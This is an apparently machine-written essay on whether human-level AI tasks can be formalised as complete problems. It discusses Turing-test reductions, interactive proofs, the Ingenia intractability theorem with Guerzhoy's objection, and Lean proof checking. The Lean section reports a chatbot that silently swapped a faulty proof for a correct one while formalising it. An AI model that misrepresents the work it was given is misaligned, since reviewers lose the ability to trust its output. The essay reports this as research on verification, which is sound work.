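Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. At 200 words a minute, five minutes allows about 1,000 words of conversation. Yampolskiy's reduction may require submitting a 300-page contract, so passing Turing's version does not provide the oracle his proof needs.

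Trazzi and Yampolskiy do not address this difference. They argue that the test "in general" is AI-complete, then use the resources needed to pass it as a guide to what human-level AI would need, starting from Turing's guess that 10⁹ bits of storage would be enough for the imitation game. But Turing's guess was about satisfactory play, while the completeness proof covers only a test with no limit on the questions.

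The results of actual tests also depend on the judges. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports that judges have classified clearly unintelligent machines as human, and that at least one human has failed the test. A human oracle is human-like by definition, so Yampolskiy's formal test cannot be quite the same as the tests people run.

### Could a stored table pass?

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass the Turing test without any intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to anything a judge could type at any point in a conversation of up to an hour. The replies are those his fictional Aunt Bertha would give. The machine only looks them up, so whatever intelligence they show is Aunt Bertha's. Block concluded that no test of behaviour alone can establish intelligence.

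This is an objection to the requirement claim but not to the reduction claim, since even a table can serve as an oracle.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that a short test can rule it out in practice. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof, in which a verifier becomes convinced of a claim by asking questions with a random element. Suppose Peter claims that two large graphs are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. Victoria cannot check this herself, so she secretly picks one of the graphs, scrambles its labels and asks him which graph it came from. Peter can always tell if the graphs differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

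Shieber treats a Turing test as a similar, though informal, proof that a machine has a general capacity for conversation. For illustration, he counts a machine as having this capacity if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible conversations. The tester samples k conversations at random. A machine without the capacity has less than an e^(−k/16) chance of responding sensibly to at least three-quarters of them. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

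A machine that relies on memory would need a table covering at least half of all possible conversations. Shieber estimates how large a table could be:

1. The smallest region that could hold one bit is about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre.
2. The part of the universe that could affect the test has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold 10¹⁸⁴ bits. Shieber rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰.
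3. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of possible texts doubles with each extra character. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, there are more than 10²⁰⁰.

At a normal speaking rate, 140 words take less than a minute. The estimate of the universe's capacity could be far too low without changing the conclusion much. At 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the test would need about 800 words, or four minutes. A table covering only half the conversations saves just one character, since halving the number of texts takes one character off their length.

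Shieber's argument against lookup tables is convincing, but he notes that it doesn't establish that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. It doesn't rule out a compact program that passes by some other narrow method. It also depends on a judge who can ask anything and demands sensible answers, and A.L.I.C.E.'s judges were less demanding.

His argument also does not show that a machine that passes can serve as an oracle for every human task. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is about tax. A machine that answers every tax question with nonsense could still respond sensibly in 99.99 per cent of conversations, and a random sample of 1,000 would probably include none about tax. But a reduction from preparing tax returns would send the machine only tax questions, so the reduction would fail every time.

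Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two tests at once by forwarding each judge's messages to the other, so that each judge is talking to a person. If software replaces the judges, as in a reduction, the program has nothing sensible to forward. He also notes that a transcript of a successful test convinces only the judge who ran it, because anyone else has to trust that the questions were not arranged in advance.

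### What the chess argument excludes

Yampolskiy judges whether another problem is complete by asking whether its instances could encode any Turing test question, and whether solving an instance would give the answer. He excludes chess because a starting position on a standard board can encode only limited information. Chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so a position can carry about 148 bits.

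That is enough for 18 characters of ordinary computer text, and "Is 7,919 prime?" has only 15. A longer question could be spread over many positions, so capacity alone does not rule chess out. The difficulty is finding positions whose best moves reveal the answer. A chess solver responds only to the current position, so it cannot combine parts of a question from different positions. Someone could choose positions whose best moves spell out the answer, but they would already have to know it.

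A more precise version of Yampolskiy's argument is that chess has a finite number of positions, so a program could in principle store the best move for each and never call the chess solver. In complexity theory, where inputs can grow without limit, access to such a solver adds nothing. The same reasoning applies to a five-minute Turing test, because a thousand words of English carry about 5,000 bits and the number of possible conversations is therefore enormous but finite. If the argument excludes standard chess, it also excludes the timed test.

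In chess on an n-by-n board, the number of positions grows without limit as n increases. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether a player can force a win in this game is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of yes/no problems that a machine can solve in exponential time. It contains NP and is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time method can solve n-by-n chess.

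So if a computer can simulate a brain in at most exponential time, every yes/no question that people can answer reduces to n-by-n chess. Under Yampolskiy's classification, the game would then be AI-hard but not AI-complete, since nobody can play perfectly on boards of every size. But the reduction would be useless for building an AGI. The chess position has to encode the run of a program that answers the question, so whoever sets up the board must already have a program that answers questions as people do.

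A game's complexity class is therefore a poor guide to whether it is AGI-complete. In 2007, Timothy Chow noted on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics that, with suitable size limits, chess and go belong to a higher complexity class than theorem-proving. He still conjectured that no two-player strategy game that people can follow is AI-complete, but he was willing to suppose that producing first-rate, original mathematics is.

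Chow called a task "AI-complete" if the methods for building a solver for it would carry over to other tasks, even if the solver itself would not. He thought the best go programs at the time were "hopelessly bad". Go programs have since surpassed every human player but cannot do other tasks, so a go solver is not a general oracle. Whether go is AI-complete in Chow's sense is harder to judge, because the programs use neural networks, which have also proved useful for language and vision.

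### Classes with no complete problem

Human-doable tasks might have no complete task, even under a careful definition. The risk is easiest to see with BPP, the class of yes/no problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time by tossing coins, answering each input correctly with probability at least 2/3.

The obvious candidate for a BPP-complete problem is modelled on bounded halting. Given a coin-tossing machine M, an input x and a time limit, the problem is to decide whether M accepts x with probability at least 2/3 within the limit. According to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, this problem is BPP-hard but not known to be in BPP. The difficulty is with machines that accept with probability just below 2/3. If the probability falls short by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the correct answer is no, but detecting the shortfall by running the machine repeatedly and counting acceptances would take around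 2²⁰⁰ runs.

A machine defines a BPP problem only if it avoids such borderline cases on every input. *Small Bounded-Error Computations and Completeness* explains that for an ordinary class like NP, a program can list all the machines with the allowed resources, and this list can be used to construct a complete problem. No such list is known for most classes that depend on an extra promise, like this one, about how the machines behave. For BPP, no program can always tell which machines keep the promise, as TU Dresden's *ATiCT exercise 02* notes.

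Sipser showed in 1982 that this difficulty can leave a class with no complete problem. He found an oracle such that, when all machines may consult it, BPP has none. Whether BPP has complete problems without an oracle is still open. Most researchers think that BPP equals P, in which case it does, but only because polynomial-time reductions can already solve everything in P. Still, Sipser's result means that any proof that BPP has a complete problem must fail with some oracle, whereas the proof for bounded halting works with all of them.

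Human-doable tasks also depend on a promise that people reliably get the answer right. Suppose the standard is that at least two-thirds of competent people agree on an answer, and consider the task of deciding whether they do for any given instruction and input. If 66.6 per cent agree, a poll would need millions of people to show that the figure is below two-thirds. One cannot tell from reading an instruction whether it will produce a case like this, so there is no obvious way to list the tasks that meet the standard.

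One remedy is to use promise problems, which lecture notes from Boston University describe for BPP. In a promise problem, the solver has to be right only on inputs that satisfy a given condition, called the promise. We could define the Turing test the same way by grading only the questions that people can reliably answer. The test would then be complete again, but deciding which questions to grade may be as hard as answering them.

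Fixed time limits create a separate problem. If the class contains every task that a person can do in eight hours, the natural candidate for a complete task is following any given instructions for an eight-hour task. But if the instructions take 20 minutes to read, this task can take eight hours and 20 minutes, which puts it outside the class. NP avoids this problem because a polynomial time limit leaves room for the extra work of simulating another machine.

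### What a better first task would need

Just as the statement of satisfiability doesn't mention machines, the statement of a comparable human task wouldn't mention what people would say or do. People would need to be able to do the task, and there would have to be a way to tell when they had succeeded.

The proof would also need to use some property that all human work shares. Cook used the locality of computation to describe any run with short clauses. Perhaps all human work can be divided into small steps, each of which needs little knowledge of the rest. A task built from such steps might be complete. Whether work divides this way is an empirical question, and there is reason to doubt it if an editor needs nine hours to divide up a ten-hour report. The activity of brain cells is also fairly local, so Cook's method could in principle turn a brain's activity into a formula. But the formula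 would have to include a full description of the brain, much as the chess position had to include the program.

Mathematics, one of Chow's examples, meets several of these conditions. A theorem can be stated without mentioning people, some people can prove new ones, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. But mathematics lacks the reduction. Karp had a mechanical rule for turning any formula into a set of inequalities, while nobody has a rule for turning a task like drafting a will into a theorem.

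## A full attempt: the proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof about human-like AI that does contain a real reduction. The proof concerns the engineer's task of building a system from examples of human behaviour, not the tasks the finished system would do. It was offered in response to companies that describe AGI as inevitable and close. The paper's abstract claims a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that no polynomial-time method can do it.

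### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and her co-authors imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who collects pairs (s, b), where s describes a situation and b is something a person did in it. Situations are strings of n bits and behaviours are strings of m bits. Dr Ingenia can draw as many pairs as time allows from a probability distribution D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that people might show in situation s. A program that picked behaviours at random would be right with probability |B_s|/|B|.

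The problem, which they name AI-by-Learning, is as follows. Given a whole number K and a way of sampling from D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A such that

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where the situation s comes from D. The search for the program may fail, as long as it succeeds with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) only have to be non-negligible, which means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large enough.

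This is a very low standard. Suppose that situations are 100 bits long, that there are 1,024 possible behaviours, and that 16 of them are appropriate in any given situation. A random choice would be right 1.56 per cent of the time. If ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n, the program has to be right 2.56 per cent of the time, and only one attempt in 100 has to produce such a program.

Dr Ingenia also has data free of errors and sampling bias, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant computationalism, the view that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program must exist. They reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, it must be harder still for real engineers, who train on text scraped from the internet.

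### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The reduction starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a number k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The input comes with a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y correctly from x.
2. No program of length at most k, however slow, predicts y with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

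The question is which case holds. For n = 100 and c = 1/2, the limit in the second case is about 50.1 per cent.

Encryption shows why it can be hard to tell perfection from chance. If y is one bit of an encrypted version of x, a short program containing the secret key predicts y perfectly, but to anyone without the key, y looks like a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard.

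Now suppose that some learning method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues use it as an oracle for Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat x as a situation and y as the behaviour, and set K = k. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 1/2.
2. Run the learning method many times on the samples. Each run returns a program.
3. Test each program on fresh samples and keep the most accurate one.
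4. If that program does clearly better than chance, answer that the first case holds. Otherwise, answer that the second does.

In the first case a perfect program exists, so each run has probability at least δ(n) of returning a program that beats chance by ε(n). If both are 0.01, the probability that 500 runs all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1 per cent. In the second case, no program of the permitted length can do better than about 50.1 per cent. Testing each program on 400,000 fresh samples distinguishes 50.1 per cent from 51 per cent almost every time. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially with n.

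This is a randomised Turing reduction, and it can distinguish the two cases only if the learning method works. With a useless method, every program would score near 50 per cent in both.

A polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a polynomial-time randomised method, with a small chance of error, for every problem in NP, which means that BPP would contain NP. Most researchers believe that it does not, but nobody has proved this. The result, which van Rooij and her co-authors call the Ingenia Theorem, is therefore that no polynomial-time method solves AI-by-Learning unless BPP contains NP.

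### Building a system and doing its tasks

The theorem holds even if every candidate program runs in polynomial time. The difficulty lies in finding the right program, and running it may be easy. Encryption is similar. A program that contains the key predicts each bit quickly, but finding the key could take longer than anyone can wait. A program can also be easy to find but slow to run. For example, a program that plays perfect n-by-n chess by trying every continuation is short and easy to write, but on a large board it would take longer than a human lifetime to choose its first move.

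So the theorem does not show that any human task is hard to do or AGI-complete. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that their result would hold even if all human thinking were tractable. If it applied to real engineering, it would bear on the timing claim, because a machine must be built before it can automate anything. It would still cover only attempts to build the machine from samples of human behaviour. Dr Ingenia may use any method, but has no other information about people. An engineer who could also study brains would face a different problem.

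Van Rooij and her co-authors draw the much larger practical conclusion that any system built in the next few decades or so will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They argue that building parts of the mind separately and then joining them would not help, because if both steps were tractable, building the whole would be too. But the theorem, like NP-completeness, describes only how the work grows with n, so it could not support a forecast about the next few decades even if it did apply to human behaviour.

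### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, thinks it does not apply. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that the proof never uses the fact that D describes human behaviour. It assumes only that a polynomial-time program can sample from D. The proof would still work if "AGI" were replaced throughout with "classifying the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. Yet a neural network learned to classify those images well in 2012. The same proof would also make it intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 (on a scale from 0 to 255), which is certainly learnable.

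Guerzhoy traces the error to two meanings of D. In the informal description, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviours, so the learning method only has to work on that distribution. In the proof, the method has to work on any distribution that a program can sample efficiently, including the ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could learn well from human data but fail completely on encrypted bits, and then it could not serve as an oracle for Perfect-vs-Chance. The reduction works if AI-by-Learning requires success on every such distribution. But then the problem is to learn any efficient function from examples, and researchers have known since the 1980s that some efficient functions cannot be learned this way.

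He compares the mistake to calling one particular formula intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete. NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all formulas, and some kinds of formula are easy to solve. If every clause has only two literals, for example, there is a fast method. The clause (x or y) means that if x is false, y must be true, so guessing the value of one variable can force the values of others, and a contradiction shows that the guess was wrong.

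The low standard in AI-by-Learning also shows how far the proof is from real behaviour. People behave in some ways more often than others. In the example with 1,024 behaviours, suppose nodding is appropriate in 5 per cent of situations. A program that always nods would be right 5 per cent of the time, almost double the 2.56 per cent required, without learning when to nod. Von Ahn and his co-authors excluded this kind of success by counting only accuracies above the best constant guess, but AI-by-Learning has no such rule. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's standard, which is hard to believe if a program that always nods could meet it.

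The argument from Dr Ingenia's advantages fails for a related reason. Perfect data make Dr Ingenia's problem easier than the one real engineers face, but having to handle every efficiently sampleable distribution may make it harder. Guerzhoy concludes that the theorem gives no lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and her co-authors that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

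### Could the proof be repaired?

One possible repair is to show that human behaviour includes the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable, so some of the pairs (s, b) might record people encrypting messages by hand. Guerzhoy doubts that this would make the learning problem hard. People may carry out only known algorithms and close variants, rather than arbitrary ones. If the data include the steps people write down, or computer code for the same algorithm, learning to predict the result may be easy. If the data leave out a secret key, prediction may be impossible, but that failure is hardly interesting, since another person without the key could not predict the result either.

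Even a proof that people sometimes behave in unlearnable ways would not be enough. If encryption by hand made up one situation in a thousand, a program could get all of those wrong and still do very well on D overall. Either the hard cases would have to make up nearly all of D, or the proof would have to be about those cases alone. Guerzhoy says the second option would also require an argument that learning them is of interest in itself.

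A repaired proof would probably also have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method about which patterns are likely. Convolutional networks, for instance, detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits natural photographs. A method with the right bias might learn human behaviour quickly while failing on most other distributions. Nobody has shown whether such a method exists for human behaviour as a whole.

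In the extreme case, the bias could be the whole answer. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and her co-authors grant, some program produces human behaviour. There is then a "learning method" that ignores its samples and prints that program in a fixed amount of time. Nobody could write this method without already having the program, so it is no help to an engineer. But its existence means that human behaviour, taken as a single distribution, cannot be intractable to learn in the theorem's sense. Repairing the theorem would require a family of distributions, such as the behaviour of every possible human society, and a proof that this family is hard to learn.

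### Later work

Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online journal, had earlier described the result more cautiously than the 2024 abstract, in a report on a talk where van Rooij presented the theorem. According to the report, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A learning method suited to human behaviour would rely on such assumptions.

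Van Rooij and Guest still hold that AI models do not explain the mind. Radboud University, where van Rooij works, reports a comparison with tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood what caused them. Similarly, a system could predict human behaviour very well and still leave psychologists with no explanation of it. This argument does not answer Guerzhoy's objection, but it does not depend on the theorem either.

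Guerzhoy's reply came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. A separate paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), classifies arguments that language models have inherent limits. It separates the claim that producing human-level language takes too much computation from the claim that the computation is feasible but no language model could learn it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy places the Ingenia Theorem in the second group, along with Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world. He finds that many sceptical arguments are claims about learning, even when they seem to be about what machines can compute.

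Guerzhoy also questions the use of the assumption that P differs from NP in such arguments. Evolution, a physical process, produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would rather doubt that P differs from NP than believe that the unlikely event happened.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. It has less force against the Ingenia Theorem, because evolution did not start from recordings of human behaviour and search for a program to fit them. Evolution also took billions of years, so its success is compatible with the view that engineers will not manage it in the next few decades. And even if P differs from NP, the particular problem evolution solved may have been easy.

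### Checking a hardness proof

Guerzhoy's substitution of ImageNet for AGI works as a general check on proofs that human-like AI is intractable. A reader can replace human behaviour with something easy to learn, such as the brightness of pictures, and look for a step that fails. If every step still holds, the proof is about a broad family that includes both, and the hardness may come entirely from its other members.

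Such a proof needs a reduction that turns every input of Perfect-vs-Chance, or of some other hard problem, into situations and the behaviours people would really show in them, so that a good learner's success or failure reveals the answer. Guerzhoy notes that nobody could prove such a reduction correct without a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. He thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, they will probably do so before anyone formally proves that it is human-level.

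## Why open-ended work resists the definition

A proof about human work requires an exact statement of the work, which most jobs lack. Suppose patients at a clinic miss one appointment in eight, and the manager gives a researcher three months and £10,000 to find out why and recommend a remedy. Many people could do this project, so it should count as human-doable under any sensible standard. To place it formally in the class of human-doable tasks, we have to state its inputs, its correct outputs and the resources the researcher may use.

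### A single job has no growth rate

Complexity classes sort problems by how quickly the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. The clinic project is a single input, so there is no growth to measure. Any single yes/no question is trivial in complexity theory, because a program that prints the right answer exists even if nobody knows which answer is right.

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, face the same difficulty in mathematics. They argue that finding proofs is inherently hard, for computers as well as for people. Their main evidence comes from the problem of deciding whether a given statement follows from the standard axioms. Like the halting problem, it is complete for the recognisable problems, so no program can solve it. But mathematicians work on particular statements, such as the Riemann hypothesis about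 the distribution of prime numbers. Dean and Naibo concede that the statements people care about may be easier or harder than the class as a whole.

One of their examples is testing whether a number is prime. The simplest method, trial division, tries one divisor after another, but the Lucas–Lehmer test is much faster for numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1, where m is an odd prime. It starts with 4, and each round squares the current number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder on division by 2ᵐ − 1. The number 2ᵐ − 1 is prime exactly when the remainder after m − 2 rounds is 0. For 31, which is 2⁵ − 1, the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0, so 31 is prime. For the 39-digit number 2¹²⁷ − 1, the test takes 125 rounds, while trial division could take more than 10¹⁹ divisions.

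A single problem can also look intractable and still be solvable. Ronald Graham asked whether colouring every whole number from 1 to n red or blue must, for large enough n, give three numbers of the same colour with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Dean and Naibo recount that Marijn Heule's team settled this in 2016. The team turned the case n = 7,825 into a formula with 3,745 variables and used a satisfiability solver to show that no assignment satisfies it. A truth table would have had 2³⁷⁴⁵ rows. The solver took over four years of processor time, and the resulting proof filled 200 terabytes. Knowing that satisfiability is NP-complete would not have helped anyone predict either figure.

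One reply is to treat the job as a member of an infinite family of jobs, but it belongs to many such families, and the work grows at different rates across them. If n is the number of clinics in the study, the work probably grows in proportion to n. If n is the number of possible remedies, such as text reminders or evening hours, and the researcher has to try every combination, the work grows as 2ⁿ, so ten remedies give 1,024 combinations. The manager asked about one clinic and mentioned neither family, so the growth rate would depend on which family we chose.

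Dean and Naibo would like a theory of "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to the statements that mathematicians are likely to formulate or find important. Michael Rabin pointed out the need for such a theory in 1974, but Dean and Naibo know of no systematic attempt to develop one. Researchers can also measure how long people take to do particular jobs, but these times don't define a class of tasks for which any of the jobs could be complete.

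### Generality depends on the sample of tasks

Weighting tasks by how likely people are to meet them means choosing a probability distribution. Majumdar builds this choice into the definition of AGI. An agent has breadth if, on a task drawn from a distribution μ, it scores at least θ with probability at least 1 − δ while staying within a budget of time, memory and other resources. Here θ is the pass mark and δ is the tolerated failure rate. Eight further conditions cover abilities such as learning, combining skills and using tools.

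Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. Majumdar proves this by picking a task on which the agent does well and one on which it does badly, putting all the probability on one or the other, and setting the pass mark between the two scores. A system that writes excellent literature reviews but cannot interview anyone would count as an AGI if every research job were a literature review. The theorem assumes only that the agent's scores differ between tasks and that any distribution is allowed, including one over a single task.

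Another theorem concerns small changes to the distribution. Suppose that the tolerated failure rate is 5 per cent and that a system fails 3 per cent of research jobs. We now make a new distribution by taking a share η of the jobs from a kind that the system always fails, and the rest from the old distribution. The failure rate becomes

0.03 × (1 − η) + η,

which passes 5 per cent when η is just over 2 per cent. If about one job in 50 changes, the system is no longer general.

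Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small changes can have this effect, but the proof requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the system's failure rate is already at the tolerated maximum. If the system never fails under the old distribution, a change of up to 5 per cent would not have this effect. The theorem also assumes that the system fails at least one possible task, as every person and machine surely does.

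If every distribution of tasks is allowed, a system can be no more general than its worst task. Majumdar proves this for a finite list of tasks, where the lowest average score over all distributions equals the lowest score on any one task. By that standard no human is general either. Majumdar accepts the obvious reply, which is to allow only some distributions, such as those based on the research that hospitals actually commission. A similar theorem about robustness is weaker than it looks. It is meant to show that a guarantee fails if some disturbance, such as rewording the instructions, makes the agent noticeably worse on any share of tasks above zero, but a guarantee that tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks still holds if rewording spoils 1 per cent.

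Majumdar also argues that no program could decide from an agent's description whether it is an AGI. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which covers programs that may run forever, whereas the agents in the definition keep to a time limit. If the list of tasks is finite and a computer can simulate and score each one, an examiner could find out by running the agent on all of them.

The dependence on a distribution matters for AGI-completeness because a reduction changes the inputs a solver receives. For example, a good translator might fail on all the stories that the translation reduction produces. In the 1980s, Leonid Levin founded a theory of average-case complexity that deals with this problem by forbidding reductions that turn common inputs into extremely rare ones. A definition of AGI-completeness could adopt the same rule, but the rule would exclude the translation reduction and probably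 many others.

### Work without an answer key

Scoring a task requires a way to tell good work from bad. In NP, certificates do this for the yes-inputs. Suppose the clinic's researcher reports that patients miss appointments because of a change to the bus timetable, and recommends starting the clinic an hour later. In an afternoon, the manager may be able to check only the report's arithmetic and references.

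He could try the remedy. Suppose that in the next month patients miss 40 of 400 appointments, where they used to miss 50. A fall at least this large would happen about one time in seven even if nothing had changed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall from 12.5 to 10 per cent by the usual statistical standards, he would need about 2,500 appointments from before the change and 2,500 from after it. Collecting the second batch would take more than six months, twice as long as the project. Even a confirmed fall would not show that the buses were the reason.

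Management and design have the same problem. A manager who hires one of two candidates never finds out how the other would have done.

### What a weak checker can verify

A checker can sometimes make up for a missing certificate by asking questions. In Shieber's example, Victoria could test Peter's claim that two graphs differ without being able to compare them herself. More generally, a checker limited to polynomial time, who can toss coins and question a powerful prover she does not trust, can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of yes/no problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

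Counting satisfying assignments shows how the questions work. Suppose Peter claims that the formula "x and y" has exactly one satisfying assignment. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the formula becomes the product xy, and his claim is that xy adds up to 1 over all four assignments. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101.

1. Peter adds up xy over both values of y but leaves x open. The sum is x × 0 + x × 1, so he sends the expression x. Victoria puts in 0 and 1, gets 0 + 1 = 1, and sees that this agrees with his claim.
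2. She picks a random value for x, say 5. The expression gives 5, so Peter must now show that 5y adds up to 5 over both values of y. He sends 5y, and 0 + 5 = 5.
3. She picks a random value for y, say 7. The expression gives 35. She works out xy herself, and 5 × 7 is also 35, so she accepts.

If Peter had claimed two satisfying assignments, he would have had to send a false expression, such as 2x. At x = 5 this gives 10, so he would need another false expression, such as 10y. At y = 7 that gives 70, but Victoria calculates 35. A false expression and the true one graph as different straight lines, which cross at most once, so he avoids detection in a given round only if she picks the crossing point. His chance of avoiding detection in either round is below 2 per cent. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, but this method takes only about 100 rounds, with longer expressions and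 a larger prime.

Victoria relies on the final step, where she evaluates the formula herself, but the clinic's manager has no formula to evaluate. He can question the researcher about her methods and treat inconsistent answers as a warning, but she could answer consistently and still be wrong about the cause.

### Getting help from a stranger

The ability to verify success can also make up for the lack of a common language. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, imagine a computer, Bob, that runs in polynomial time and wants to solve a hard problem. Alice is powerful enough to solve it, but Bob does not know her language. He proceeds as follows:

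1. He goes through the possible interpreters, which are programs that translate between his messages and hers.
2. With each interpreter, he asks Alice to prove her answer to him by an interactive proof.
3. If the proof fails, he tries the next interpreter. If it succeeds, he accepts the answer.

A wrong interpreter wastes Bob's time but is very unlikely to mislead him, because an interactive proof protects the checker even from a liar. For PSPACE-complete problems, Bob succeeds with every helpful Alice. Alice is helpful if some polynomial-time partner could use her answers to solve the problem, whatever messages she has exchanged before. This definition excludes an Alice who secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse each answer, because Bob could not read her answers without knowing the tosses.

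Juba and Sudan also prove that for any problem outside PSPACE, and for any method Bob might use, there is a helpful Alice with whom he fails. The proof assumes that if Alice is a possible partner, so is anyone who behaves like her but speaks an efficiently translated version of her language. Without a common language, Bob can therefore learn only what he could also have verified from a prover he distrusted. He must also search for the right interpreter, and if it is 40 bits long, there are about a trillion candidates of that length. Juba and Sudan show that exponential search is unavoidable in general, assuming that PSPACE is larger than BPP.

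Finding a prompt that gets good work out of an unfamiliar AI system is a similar search. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can try 20 prompts in an hour and keep the best. If the clinic's manager had to spend six months testing the remedy each prompt produced, trying 20 prompts would take ten years.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Mathematics seems to be the kind of research with the best way to check results, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. OpenAI used Lean for the AI-generated proof it announced about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof concerns a famous open question, and as far as Dean and Naibo knew in 2024, no computer had yet settled a question of that kind.

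Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that a proof Lean accepts shows that the theorem is true, if someone has translated its statement faithfully. Lean's acceptance does not show that the written proof is right, because the AI may have changed the argument while translating it.

They demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

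Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. In one lemma, the written paper controls m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean result uses m + 5. This weaker result does not confirm the lemma as written. Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI's written proof is correct.

An AI can also mistranslate the statement. If it has to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writes "prime" instead of "odd", Lean can accept a proof of the wrong statement, because both are true. Definitions can hide errors as well. In Lean's mathematical library, the function that returns the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so Lean can accept a proof about a smallest member that does not exist.

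Bastounis and his co-authors prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity of this kind, even with an oracle for the halting problem. The result concerns an infinite family of texts, so it does not show that any particular paper is hard to translate. Their practical evidence is more worrying. In 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. In its paper, Meta claimed success for 56 per cent of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined that book, found no statement without a fatal error.

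The clinic project has the same gap between the formal claim and the intended one. A program could check every calculation in the researcher's report, but not whether she defines a missed appointment the way the manager does. He may or may not want to count patients who cancel an hour beforehand.

### Actions that change the task

An oracle in complexity theory always returns the same answer to the same query, but studying a clinic can change it. If a researcher telephones 200 patients to ask why they miss appointments, the calls also remind them to come. Attendance improves, and she can no longer observe what those patients would have done without a call.

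Majumdar's definitions can describe open-ended work. They define a task as an environment and a score. The environment determines the probability of each possible next observation from everything that has happened so far. The agent also chooses its next action based on the whole history so far, and the score depends on the complete history. A text solver could serve as the agent if a program sent it the full record before each decision, though the program would have to send the early entries many times.

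Testing is harder because the first researcher changes the clinic she studies, so comparing two researchers on the same task would require two identical clinics. An accurate simulation would solve this, but its designers would have to know why patients miss appointments, which is what the project is supposed to find out.

The goal may also change. Suppose the researcher finds after a month that a third of the "missed" appointments are booking errors, in which the computer gave two patients the same slot. She should then tell the manager and investigate the booking system instead. If the score depends on explaining the patients' behaviour, she loses marks for the most useful thing she could do. Majumdar's framework includes a function that turns a goal into a scored task, but takes that function as given, although working out what the task should be is a large part of research.

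We could use the manager's verdict at the end of the three months as the score. Changing the goal would then be one more action for him to judge. But his verdict depends on what the researcher tells him, so a persuasive report with a false conclusion could score higher than a true one that he finds dull. We could avoid this by using the verdict he would give if he knew all the facts, but then nobody could calculate the score.

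### A theory of tasks

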